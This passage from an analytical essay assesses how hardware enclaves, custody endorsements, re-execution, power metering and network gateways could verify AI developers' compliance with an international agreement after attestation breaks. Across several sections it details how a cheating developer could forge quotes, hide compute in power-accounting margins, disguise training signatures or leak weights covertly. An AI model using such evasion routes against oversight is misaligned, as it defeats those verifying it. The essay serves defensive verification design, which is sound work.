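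The tendency is still informative because these projects had reasons to resist it. Many promised that anyone could take part, and restricting membership meant giving up some of that promise. The WireTap researchers had recommended this restriction. *Intel SGX seems dead for blockchain applications*, a discussion on the Polkadot blockchain's forum, quotes them as saying that the only existing mitigation was to run servers in physically secure places. One participant wrote that the attack "blows up the possibility of permissionless participation". The same person thought it mattered less for banks and other trusted providers, but said it brought back the need for "full trust" in them.

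Schneier (2025) says in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves are meant to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from whoever controls the data. The responses to WireTap and TEE.fail partly reversed that separation. Secret planned to let machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud join without a vote, because Azure can confirm that a machine is in one of its data centres. By 2026, according to the Ritual essay, Azure machines could join this way, while others needed approval.

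### AI services and the locked data centre

Secret also sells private AI inference through its SecretAI product. On the day TEE.fail became public, Secret Network said customers did not need to do anything. The company operates all the SecretAI servers itself and keeps them with certified cloud providers. It argued that physical access was "effectively impossible" there, and that an outsider would also have to redirect customers' traffic to a fraudulent server. As an extra precaution, it joined Phala, Oasis and others in Proof of Cloud, a scheme in which members check that each other's servers are in data centres.

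This is a fair answer to a customer who worries about a stranger with an interposer. It is much less reassuring to one who worries about Secret or its cloud provider, and protection from them was a large part of the reason to use an enclave. "Effectively impossible" is also too strong. The Ritual essay takes data-centre security seriously, but warns that an insider with brief access could still carry out the attack.

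The essay adds that a government may not need to touch the hardware. In the United States, national security letters can require a company to hand over records and forbid it from telling the customer. The essay reports more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. Such a letter would not by itself decrypt an enclave's memory, but the company controls the firmware and network connections around the enclave. A treaty partner would have to consider this before accepting another country's cloud provider as a neutral custodian.

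Public statements about TEE.fail from the largest cloud companies are hard to find, so the evidence about AI services comes mainly from small companies that have an interest in defending their products.

### Signal's plan for a broken enclave

The messaging service Signal planned for enclave failure before it happened. Signal encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them, which means users who lose their phones can also lose their account keys. Signal wanted to let them recover the keys with a short PIN, but anyone who obtained the stored data could try every possible PIN. Signal therefore keeps the data in enclaves that limit the number of guesses.

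*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called SVR3 that splits the recovery data among Intel SGX enclaves on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP enclaves on Google's, and Nitro enclaves on Amazon's. An attacker who breaks two of the three still gets no more guesses than the normal limit. Running the servers costs about a quarter of a US cent per user each year, and a recovery takes about a third of a second.

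Signal chose security over availability here. All three groups of servers must be working before anyone can recover a key, so a failure at one cloud company stops recovery for everyone. Signal could accept this because phones keep their own copy of the secret. If a group of servers fails, the app can make a new backup elsewhere, and only people who lose their phones before then lose data.

The plan also covers patches. The recovery data exists only in the enclaves' memory, so restarting a server for a microcode update would erase its copy. Signal instead adds new servers on patched hardware, lets them copy the data, and then shuts down the old ones. Changing the enclave's software takes longer because each phone app contains a list of the measurements and platform versions it will accept, and a new release needs about 90 days to reach nearly everyone. Until then, Signal has to run the old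 and new services side by side. An overseer that runs its own verifier could change what it accepts much faster.

SVR3's security depends on nobody breaking all three kinds of enclave before Signal can notice the first break and replace the affected servers. Two later attacks, Battering RAM and DDRop, each work on both Intel and AMD processors, so using different chips provides less protection against someone with physical access to the memory. Spreading the servers across three cloud companies still helps, because an attacker would need access to machines at each.

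No public break has tested SVR3, and it may no longer be in use. Connell and colleagues reported in 2024 that part of the system had reached millions of users and that Signal was still deploying the rest. In January 2025, Signal's developers removed an SVR3 credentials field, which they described as deprecated, from the server code. The project is good evidence that it is practical for a large service to prepare for a broken enclave, but it doesn't show how well the preparations would work.

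### Where AI oversight differs

PowerDVD is the closest match to AI oversight in one respect, because CyberLink needed protection from the machine's owner. The security blog Unmitigated Risk points out that SGX was designed for this situation, with film protection as one of its main uses, and that a successful attacker gained only one key or one film. An AI developer hiding a forbidden training run would have far more to gain and could spend far more on the attack.

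The main remedy in 2025 was to accept only approved operators in trusted data centres. This could work for oversight when a developer rents machines from a cloud company that the overseer trusts and that has no stake in the result. It fails when the developer owns the data centre, because a list of approved machines would keep out a stranger with a forged attestation quote but would include the developer's own machines.

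The blockchain cases are also mostly about confidentiality. Secret Network's users lost privacy while the ledger stayed correct. Forged quotes would do more harm to signed records of what a developer trained if the overseer had nothing else to check those records against. Crust and Automata are better comparisons because people used their enclaves to support claims about what a machine had done, but their responses are the least well documented.

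An overseer has some advantages over CyberLink. It deals with a few professional operators instead of millions of film viewers, and it can make patching a condition of approval. But if one developer runs most of the machines, refusing its quotes could halt a service that many people use. The developer, its customers and perhaps its government would all press the overseer to accept out-of-date hardware. That pressure would be stronger than the pressure on CyberLink, which accepted such hardware only to avoid annoying film viewers.

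The known attackers in all these cases were researchers who reported their attacks. Secret froze registration within a day in 2022 and later closed the network before WireTap became public, both times because someone had warned it. A developer forging quotes would not send a warning, so an overseer should treat these response times as the best case.

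## Limiting what one compromised machine can expose

An overseer may get no warning of a break, so the designer has to limit the damage in advance. They can reduce what each machine holds and restrict which machines receive anything. Both measures add expense or inconvenience, and both work less well when the operator is the one being inspected.

### Separate keys, rotation and deletion

Secret Network's past transactions all became readable because every enclave held the same master secret. A designer can avoid this by giving each group of machines its own key and replacing the keys regularly. If an overseer divides a fleet into 20 groups and gives each group a new key every month, the fleet uses 240 keys in a year. If the groups handle similar amounts of data, a thief who copies one key can read about 1/240 of the year's records.

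The keys have to be independent for this to work. If software computes all 240 from one master secret, anyone who copies that secret can compute them too. Independent keys take more work to deliver and back up, and machines in different groups can no longer read each other's data directly.

Machines can rotate a key with little computation by hashing the old key to get the new one, then deleting the old one. (AMD's firmware seeds form a similar chain in the opposite direction.) If the machines rotate keys this way each month, a thief who copies March's key cannot compute February's, but can compute April's and every later one. To protect later months too, the machines must add fresh random data at each rotation. This fails if the thief still has access to the machine and can read the new data, so rotation protects later records only once someone has repaired or removed the compromised machine.

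Deleting an old key from disk may not destroy every copy of it. *Trust is in the Keys of the Beholder* (Jackson, 2017), a thesis on SGX, describes how an enclave can encrypt its secrets with a key specific to that enclave and processor, then store them on any untrusted disk. This process, called sealing, lets the enclave recover its data after a restart. However, the operator can copy the sealed file before the enclave deletes it, and open the copy if an attack on that processor later succeeds. Short-lived keys are therefore safer if they exist only in the enclave's memory, although a power failure then destroys them and the machine has to get new ones from somewhere else.

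### Splitting a secret

If machines need a secret only occasionally, no single machine has to hold all of it. To split a key between two machines, the designer can generate a random string as long as the key, give it to the first machine, and give the second machine the XOR (bitwise combination) of the key and that string. Each piece alone looks random, but XORing the two recovers the key. More general schemes split a secret into n pieces so that any k of them are enough to recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing. Signal's key recovery service splits users' data among three cloud companies in a similar way.

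Splitting a secret across machines protects it in storage, but if one machine reassembles the pieces to use them, an attacker only has to break that machine. Secure multi-party computation avoids this by having the machines calculate a result together without assembling the secret. The method adds delay and network traffic, so it is practical for small operations such as signing a message, but running a large AI model this way would be far slower.

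### Why more operators help integrity and harm secrecy

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that adding operators improves integrity but weakens secrecy. When several operators run the same job, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has falsified the result, but any dishonest operator can leak a secret they all hold.

Suppose an attacker compromises each of n operators independently with probability p. Then:

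chance of undetected falsification = p^n

chance that a shared secret leaks = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table below gives the results for p = 0.1. The last column is for the case where the operators hold pieces of the secret and a majority of the pieces is needed to recover it.

| Operators | Undetected falsification | Leak, if each holds the whole secret | Leak, if a majority of pieces is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
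| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.0086 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.65 | 0.00015 |

The falsification column assumes that every operator does the whole job, so five operators cost about five times as much as one. It also assumes that someone trustworthy compares all the results and investigates any difference. The same AI calculation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the comparison has to allow a margin, and falsified results within that margin might go undetected. The leak columns assume that an attacker who compromises an operator gets everything that operator holds.

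Independence is the least realistic assumption. If there is also a 1% chance that a single flaw lets the attacker compromise all five operators at once, the chance of undetected falsification rises about a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to about 0.01. Using chips from several vendors can reduce this shared risk. Governments can also create shared risk, since operators in one country may all receive the same secret order. Spreading whole copies of a secret across countries doesn't help, because a single compromised country is enough to leak it.

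All machines that belong to the same developer should count as one operator. An overseer who asks a developer to run a job on five of its own servers gets almost no protection against that developer.

### What an overseer's enclave would hold

These measures suit some contents much better than others:

- Model weights: nobody can rotate these, because a leaked copy keeps working. The owner can send them to as few machines as possible and have the machines erase them after each test. It could also place parts of a large model on different servers, so that one broken server exposes only a part, at the cost of slower communication. If the developer runs the test on its own machines, the weights need no protection from the operator, and the evaluator's questions are the main secret at risk.
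- Test questions: an evaluator can replace leaked questions, but good ones are expensive to write. It could divide 1,000 questions into ten sets and use one set per test, so that a leak costs a tenth of the supply. The score becomes less precise in return. For a model that gets half the answers right, the standard error rises from about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 questions to 5 with 100. Giving each developer slightly different wording would help the evaluator trace a leak.
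- Audit logs: the enclave can encrypt each entry with the overseer's public key, while the overseer keeps the private key elsewhere. Someone who breaks the enclave can then read new entries as it writes them, but cannot decrypt old ones. If the enclave also sends a hash of each entry to several outside parties immediately, nobody can later rewrite the entry without being caught. Neither step helps if the entry was false from the start.
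- Signing keys: each machine should have its own key, with a certificate that expires after perhaps a day. A thief who loses access to the machine can then sign in its name only until the certificate expires. A regulator could split its licensing key among several offices, but losing too many pieces would stop all renewals and might shut down honest operators' chips.

### Deciding which machines may join

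A verifier can keep an allow list of the machines it will accept and refuse all others, even if their quotes are valid. The list is strongest if it contains the platform identities from Intel's certificates, because the verifier will then reject quotes signed with a key copied from a second-hand server unless that server is on the list. A list of approved companies or network addresses is easier to maintain, but the verifier then needs some other way to connect a quote to the company or address.

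Another option is to admit a machine only when existing members invite it. A commenter on the Ritual essay argues that this need not concentrate control, provided the procedure keeps out people who pose as many separate participants. A treaty body could similarly require several member states to approve each machine. Any such list causes delays, because an operator that replaces a broken server has to wait for approval before using the new one. Whoever controls the list can also use it to shut out a rival.

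Someone also has to decide which machines belong on the list. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that users of confidential virtual machines already trust the data centre implicitly and should be able to verify which one it is. Custody endorsements are meant to provide the evidence for that check.

### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's version is a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define its format, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes the process around it:

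1. The cloud company records the permanent identity number of every processor in its fleet.
2. A server generates a second identity number when it first starts. A factory reset replaces this number. Intel signs a manifest that ties the number to the processors inside the server.
3. An issuer, such as the cloud company, signs an endorsement that contains the server's replaceable number, the owner's name, and start and end dates.
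4. The verifier compares the number in the endorsement with the one in the server's attestation evidence. If they match, it reports the owner's name, and the overseer's policy determines whether that owner is acceptable.

A match shows that the issuer has vouched for the server's ownership, but it doesn't show where the server is. A server keeps its number until someone resets it, even if it is stolen or a dishonest provider secretly hands it to an accomplice. Someone who copies the attestation key from an endorsed server can also forge quotes with the matching number. But keys from servers without the endorsement are useless to a forger, so the overseer has far fewer machines to worry about.

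Bronk and colleagues provide no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. A server stolen in its first month could keep passing for almost five years unless the issuer revoked the certificate behind the endorsement. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes, with renewal at each TCB recovery. They also suggest signing each batch of servers under a separate intermediate certificate, so the issuer can revoke one batch without affecting the others.

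The endorsement gives no evidence about the hypervisor or other host software. Rezabek and colleagues' design provides some when a customer rents an entire server, by combining a TDX quote with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module. The module's signing key works only if the server started with approved firmware and host software. Flashbots says this is harder to deploy because cloud companies have to give customers access to the module and support measured boot. The prototype runs on Google Cloud.

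The Ritual essay, published in the first half of 2026, predicted that operators would delay adopting Intel's scheme, because Intel planned to eventually put endorsements inside quotes and any system built earlier might be wasted. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, Benny_Intel announced a first tool that could only extract the identity numbers. By 23 July, Bronk and colleagues, who work for Intel, listed open-source tools that sign and check endorsements. The format is still a draft, and cloud companies have to choose to issue the endorsements. The Ritual essay's writer knew of no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP.

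### Google's host registry and Proof of Cloud

The Ritual essay criticised the fact that a TDX quote from a Google server looked the same as one from a server in a basement. Google has since closed this gap. Flashbots reports that Google now has a public registry of its TDX hosts. A verifier takes the platform's identity number from the Intel certificate and looks it up with a single web request.

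According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, the record gives the server's zone and the date Google last provisioned the server's attestation certificates. A second check ties the quote to one virtual machine: Google puts a hash of the customer's project number, the zone and the virtual machine's number into a field of the quote, so a quote from another virtual machine will not match. Google's tutorial demonstrates these checks on the virtual machine itself, but an overseer should run them on its own computer and get the expected numbers from a source it trusts.

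The registry covers only Google's servers, and a verifier must trust Google about the location. Flashbots would prefer Intel's scheme, which any hosting company can adopt, but added Google's check to its verification software because that check was already available. Microsoft and Amazon also sign evidence that a machine runs in their clouds. On Azure, however, the main TDX measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and the customer's operating system appears only in separate evidence managed by that layer.

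The Proof of Cloud Alliance takes a different approach for hosts that cannot or will not sign endorsements. zkVerify (2025), a company that joined the alliance that December, describes its aim as a shared public registry that links hardware identities to verified physical locations. The plan has three levels:

- At level 1, people check that particular hardware is under a particular provider's control.
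- Level 2 adds cryptographic evidence from a Trusted Platform Module, based on Rezabek and colleagues' design.
- Level 3 adds continuous monitoring.

Only level 1 was working when the Ritual essay appeared. The alliance's website accepted quotes for checking, but the public could not yet search the registry. Having people check every processor is too slow for a large fleet. A level 1 entry shows that witnesses were satisfied when they checked, but the server could have moved since. Still, the approach resembles arms inspection more than a provider's signature does, because the witnesses can come from outside the company that runs the machine. Some alliance members sell services that depend on the registry, so an overseer would want its own witnesses.

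### The objection that this returns trust to the operator

A reader of the Ritual essay objected that its first half explains why enclaves are unsafe for valuable secrets, especially against a government, while its second half recommends trusting a few large cloud companies. They asked whether the real message was that enclaves don't work and people should "just trust GCE/Azure/AWS".

The writer replied that the first half of the essay is about machines in an attacker's hands. A cloud company's endorsement addresses that problem by showing that the machine is in a guarded data centre. The writer accepted that this concentrates trust in a few companies, but hopes that Intel's scheme and Proof of Cloud will let smaller hosts provide the same evidence. The writer also conceded that endorsements do not protect against a government that can compel the cloud company.

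The reply works for an ordinary cloud customer who mainly worries about curious staff or other customers. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's system before moving to Apple, as saying that confidential computing is for "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". Glaze thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the trust boundary altogether.

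The concession about governments is much more serious for a treaty. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell. If they do, a government with power over both the chip maker and the cloud company could obtain the encrypted data and the keys to read it. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a rival state would have reason to worry.

### When the operator is the party under inspection

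A custody endorsement is weakest when an AI developer owns the data centre, because the developer's signature shows only that the developer controls the machine, which the overseer already knew. The endorsement still has some use as a declaration, since it gives inspectors a list of servers to look for and makes it harder for the developer to use a key from an undeclared server.

Joint custody would add evidence from someone else. The developer and the overseer could each hold one of two keys to a locked room, or each put their own seal on a server's case. This could address the problem that Elod raised on Intel's forum, where someone copies a key before the server is locked away. One possible procedure is:

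1. Inspectors examine the server for interposers and other changes.
2. Both parties close and seal it.
3. The operator performs a factory reset, which gives the server a new identity.
4. Both parties endorse the new identity until the next inspection.
5. If anyone breaks a seal, the verifier stops trusting the server's quotes until the parties repeat the procedure.

Intel would first have to confirm that a reset makes previously copied keys useless for the new identity. Intel's endorsement format could support part of the procedure. Bronk and colleagues allow someone other than the owner to issue an endorsement, and separate endorsements can cover the same server, so a verifier could require one from the developer and one from the overseer. However, the format has room only for the owner's name, so a statement that inspectors had sealed the server on a certain date would need a separate format.

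Seals reveal tampering only when someone checks them. If inspectors visit every 90 days and find a broken seal, up to 90 days of quotes are in doubt. Cameras or electronic seals could shorten that period, but the overseer would then have to protect those devices from the operator. The developer may worry that inspectors will steal its secrets or plant a device, which is one reason for both parties to be present whenever a case is open.

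Repairs could become the largest cost. A site with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If each needed opening once a year, inspectors would have to attend more than three openings a day. An overseer could reduce this cost by sealing only the few servers that hold test questions or sign logs, and treating quotes from the rest of the site as weaker evidence.

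## Adding checks that do not rest on the same hardware

Seals and separate keys limit the damage from one compromised machine, but an overseer who relies on quotes still learns about a developer's work only from the developer's own chips. To keep some assurance after a break, the overseer needs evidence that a forged quote cannot alter. Power meters, network records, repeated calculations and site staff can all provide such evidence. Several checks add little if one fault can disable them all, so a designer should examine what each check depends on before counting them.

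### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Engineers call a single fault that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an overseer runs three checks and each misses a violation with probability 0.2. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

Now suppose that two of the checks rely on the same hardware, and that there is a 0.1 chance that someone has broken it. After a break, those two checks see nothing and only the third can catch the violation:

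0.9 × 0.008 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.027

The overall chance of a miss is over three times higher, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the case where the hardware is broken. A fourth check with the same miss rate would lower the chance only to 0.021 if it used that hardware too, but to 0.005 if it relied on something else.

The calculation treats the break as random, which is probably too optimistic. A developer with a working attack can choose to cheat only while the attack works. The overseer then has one useful check out of three, and the chance of a miss is 0.2.

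### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. One layer uses features inside the AI chips, two use separate devices and three rely on people. The proposal covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and draws on 18 interviews with experts.

A complete layer has to do four jobs: confirm that declared work ran as described, check that it followed the rules, find undeclared work on known machines, and find hidden machines. A cheater would exploit whichever job the overseer does worst, so that job largely determines the strength of the whole arrangement.

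| Layer | What it observes | What it still shows if quotes are forged | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed records of the code, data and models a chip used | Nothing reliable, if the records rest on the broken hardware | Basic versions on sale; versions fit for a treaty need research | Little beyond the agreed results, if the protection holds |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or in and out of the site | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Designs and software simulation | Only hashes in the most private design |
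| Analog sensors | Power, heat or electromagnetic emissions | Roughly how busy the chips are, and signs of training | Tests on single GPUs and simulated data centres | Activity patterns; fast readings may reveal a model's structure |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and decide to report | Violations and tampering that staff know about | Could start soon | Confidential details in a report |
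| Interviews | Admissions, and contradictions between accounts | Violations that staff fail to conceal | Could start soon | Whatever the questions touch on |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | Violations and hidden sites, even without cooperation | In use for other treaties | Possibly far more than the agreement requires |

The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably omit others, such as data-centre builders and maintenance staff. It is hard to keep a secret when hundreds of people know it. An overseer could make reporting easier by meeting employees regularly in person and by letting them see some of their employer's declarations, so they can recognise a false one.

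However, a violator could restrict the secret to a small, closely watched group, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. Intelligence agencies can work without the developer's cooperation, but other countries may be unable to check their evidence. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three layers as unclear. An overseer could start using them soon after a hardware break, but would struggle to estimate how likely they are to catch a violation.

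### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Repeating part of a calculation is a direct test of the developer's records. It needs a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides help to secure. A check could run as follows:

1. While a job runs, the developer saves its inputs, code, settings and intermediate results, and sends hashes of these files to the overseer.
2. The overseer later picks a random sample of the records.
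3. The developer loads the matching files into the trusted cluster, which confirms that they fit the earlier hashes.
4. The cluster repeats that part of the job and compares the results.
5. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, leaves the cluster.

The overseer supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves the room. Processors with known flaws are less of a risk in the cluster than at the developer's own site, because the developer never has unsupervised access to the machines.

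The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random samples include at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 samples would include at least one false record with probability 0.96. If 1% were false, about 300 samples would give a probability of 0.95.

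These figures assume the cluster recognises every false record it tests. That is difficult because honest AI calculations do not always repeat exactly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in language models this order often depends on how busy the server is. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even a correct computation may not match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it, so this comparison also needs a margin for error.

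Exact matching is possible if both sides use the same model, software and type of chip, though *DiFR* points out that real services often mix several. The problem may be getting easier, since Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software in April 2026 that makes a large production model's calculations repeatable, apparently with little slowdown. An overseer could make such software a condition of approval.

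Training records need further tests because a developer might be able to fabricate a plausible record of training that never happened. Baker and colleagues list checking the code and data for such fabrication as an open research problem.

The overseer should also secure the cluster with guards, locks and inspected equipment rather than attestation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose verifiers repeat AI requests inside attested enclaves, which receive the key to the encrypted records. This protects customers' privacy, but if attestation broke, the repeated runs would be as vulnerable as the evidence they were meant to check.

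The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes re-running declared workloads among its checks. The facilities needed for this are at an early stage. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed trusted clusters as still to be built. A year later, Cankaya and colleagues left the verification facility outside their design, and neither group reports a working one.

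### Comparing declared computing with power use

An overseer who re-runs the recorded jobs cannot detect a job that the developer left out of the records. A power meter measures the energy used by everything the machine runs, so the overseer could compare that total with the energy the declared jobs should have needed.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work such a comparison could miss. The energy used over a period is:

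total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

The meter gives only the total. The energy for one arithmetic operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the overseer has to accept any total that honest work could explain. This leaves room for:

hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty about declared energy + uncertainty about overhead) / lowest energy per hidden operation

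On NVIDIA A100 chips, a declared operation in a common 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The cheapest hidden operation took about 0.51. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The worst case arose when declared work used 42% of the machine's capacity:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. The result means the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format.

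This is an upper limit, and real hardware may not be able to reach it. In a direct test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity while keeping the energy within the range that honest work could explain. They then calculated how the upper limit would change if the overseer knew more:

| What the overseer knows, each row adding to the last | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
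|---|---|
| Energy use, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Energy measured by re-running the declared work, but not the chip's clock speed | About 1 |
| The chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work resembles two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for the overhead | 0.059 |

Re-running the work helps very little unless the clock speed is known, because clock speed and voltage affect how much energy each operation uses. A chip could attest its own clock speed, but that evidence would be unreliable after the kind of break this check is meant to cover. An antenna beside the rack might measure the clock speed instead. Kimpson and colleagues say no method is ready to deploy.

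In Gloria Z's example, 1% of a large site would be enough for a forbidden training run, and even the lowest figure, about 6%, is well above that. The measurements also come from the A100's own energy counter in a cooperative laboratory, and the researchers have not extended the calculation to a whole data centre. Power accounting could expose a large undeclared project, but an overseer should not use it as the main evidence that a site has no small undeclared project.

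### Recognising training from its power pattern

Power readings are more useful for identifying the type of work. Training repeats a cycle of calculation, communication and model updates, which produces a power pattern that ordinary use of a model usually lacks. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study had measured false alarms in power-based detection of training. Several tests since then have begun to measure these.

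In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached an external current probe to one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads for five seconds at a time. Their detector distinguished training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. They also tested four ways of disguising training. Detection stayed at 99% or higher for three of them but fell to between 48 and 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for another sign of training raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

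The overseer has to own the probe. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could forge or replay power readings from software on the chip. But an external probe needs physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. Developers may object, because researchers have used physical emissions to work out the structure of AI models.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a check that needs no examples of cheating. It records the GPU's supply current during declared work and raises an alarm when later readings look different. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes it was scored on, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If that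 rate held across 10,000 separately monitored GPUs, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so they would need a way to combine the results.

The same test shows why a designer should ask how a check fails. When Kimpson left a type of declared work out of the reference recording, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously during that work, so an overseer would notice the mistake. When training contaminated the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training while raising no alarms on honest work. Testing the monitor with known training exposes some of these silent failures but not all. The overseer should therefore supervise the reference recording directly rather than rely on an attestation quote to establish what the machine was running during it.

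One meter for a whole site would be cheaper and less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It still caught at least 87% of runs under the most effective disguise they tried, using a full day of readings. In small-scale experiments, that disguise also required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

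The evidence is promising for large runs, but it comes entirely from simulated data. The main training run accounted for 90% of the simulated AI computing load, so the test is weak evidence that a site meter would detect a run using 1%. Other work with a similar rhythm can also set off the alarm.

### Recording network traffic

A developer that trains a model in secret usually needs to move it somewhere it can be used. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on every data line between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the overseer. The developer stores the original data and must later produce selected parts, which a separate facility can compare with the declared work.

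The design avoids any processor that both sides have to trust, so a forged attestation quote would not affect its safeguards. Optical splitters, which passively divide the light in a fibre, give each side a copy of the signals it needs to check the other's equipment. The gateway overwrites parts of each message that could carry hidden information and releases messages on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it needs, so neither can choose the result.

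The gateway has two main limits. It can make the results of hidden work harder to get out, but it does not detect the work itself. Also, AI outputs vary slightly when a calculation is repeated, and these variations could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. More repeatable calculations would reduce this risk, so progress on re-running work would help too.

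Taps inside the data centre could reveal more, because they would capture the data that chips exchange during a hidden job. According to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would require changing proprietary hardware next to the chips, and encrypted traffic would be useful only if the developer shared the key. As of June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had simulated the outer gateway in software but had not built it. They expected a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, which makes it a sensible early pilot.

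### A secure device beside the AI chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more ambitious approach called flexHEG, which adds a "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around both reveals tampering, or permanently disables the chip if someone tries to open it. In one of the stronger designs, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor, so the overseer does not have to trust the chip's internal operation.

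Some versions would be much less independent. A firmware update could add similar checks to existing chips fairly quickly, but it would rely on the security already built into them, so it would be a poor backup if that security had failed.

The guarantee processor in the stronger design is a new root of trust that can also break. It holds secret keys and reports on machines the overseer cannot inspect, so someone who copied a key might be able to forge its reports. Ansari calls it a single point of failure. If every server uses the same design, one flaw could affect the whole fleet. The enclosure also creates a risk for the developer, since a false tamper alarm could destroy an expensive chip.

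FlexHEG could still be stronger than the attestation in a server processor, because its designers can prioritize security over speed, publish the design and choose suppliers that the overseer trusts. But one hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security module they had obtained. An overseer should plan for flexHEG revocations, patches and forged reports, and keep at least one power meter whose readings do not pass through flexHEG.

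The project has also moved more slowly than its supporters hoped. *flex HEGs memo* (2024) aimed to demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power, only a small part of the system. In April 2026, Ansari still listed on-chip metering, including flexHEG designs, as needing research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts serious work. Devices added to existing servers could arrive sooner but would be easier to separate from the chip.

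### How independent the layers are

Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent". The claim is strongest for independence between the three broad groups of layers. A forged attestation quote does not change the reading on an external power meter, and neither the quote nor the reading affects what an employee knows.

The layers within each group have more in common. Network taps and power sensors would both need protected enclosures, inspectors and trusted computers to analyse the results. If the developer compromised those computers, it could undermine both layers at once. Power accounting also needs re-execution to confirm that the declared work ran.

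Whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all depend on people who know about the violation. Keeping that group small and loyal would weaken all three, as would strong counterintelligence. Replacing more staff with AI would too, although intelligence agencies could still intercept messages or observe a site.

Baker and colleagues argue that the human layers also protect the technical ones, because an attempt to defeat a technical check involves more people who could reveal it. This is convincing for a secret change to a chip's design, which many people at the manufacturer would normally see, but less so for the attacks of 2025 and 2026, which may need only one technician. Very few people might know that the developer was forging quotes, though more would probably know about the training run it was hiding.

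Designers would be safer planning around three groups of evidence than six independent layers. They can find more specific links between checks by listing the keys, chips, software, buildings and people that each check needs. Anything listed under several checks could make them fail together.

### Chips from several vendors

Using more than one chip vendor does not guarantee protection from a shared fault, because TEE.fail affected Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption has the same gaps, even though their processors have different designs.

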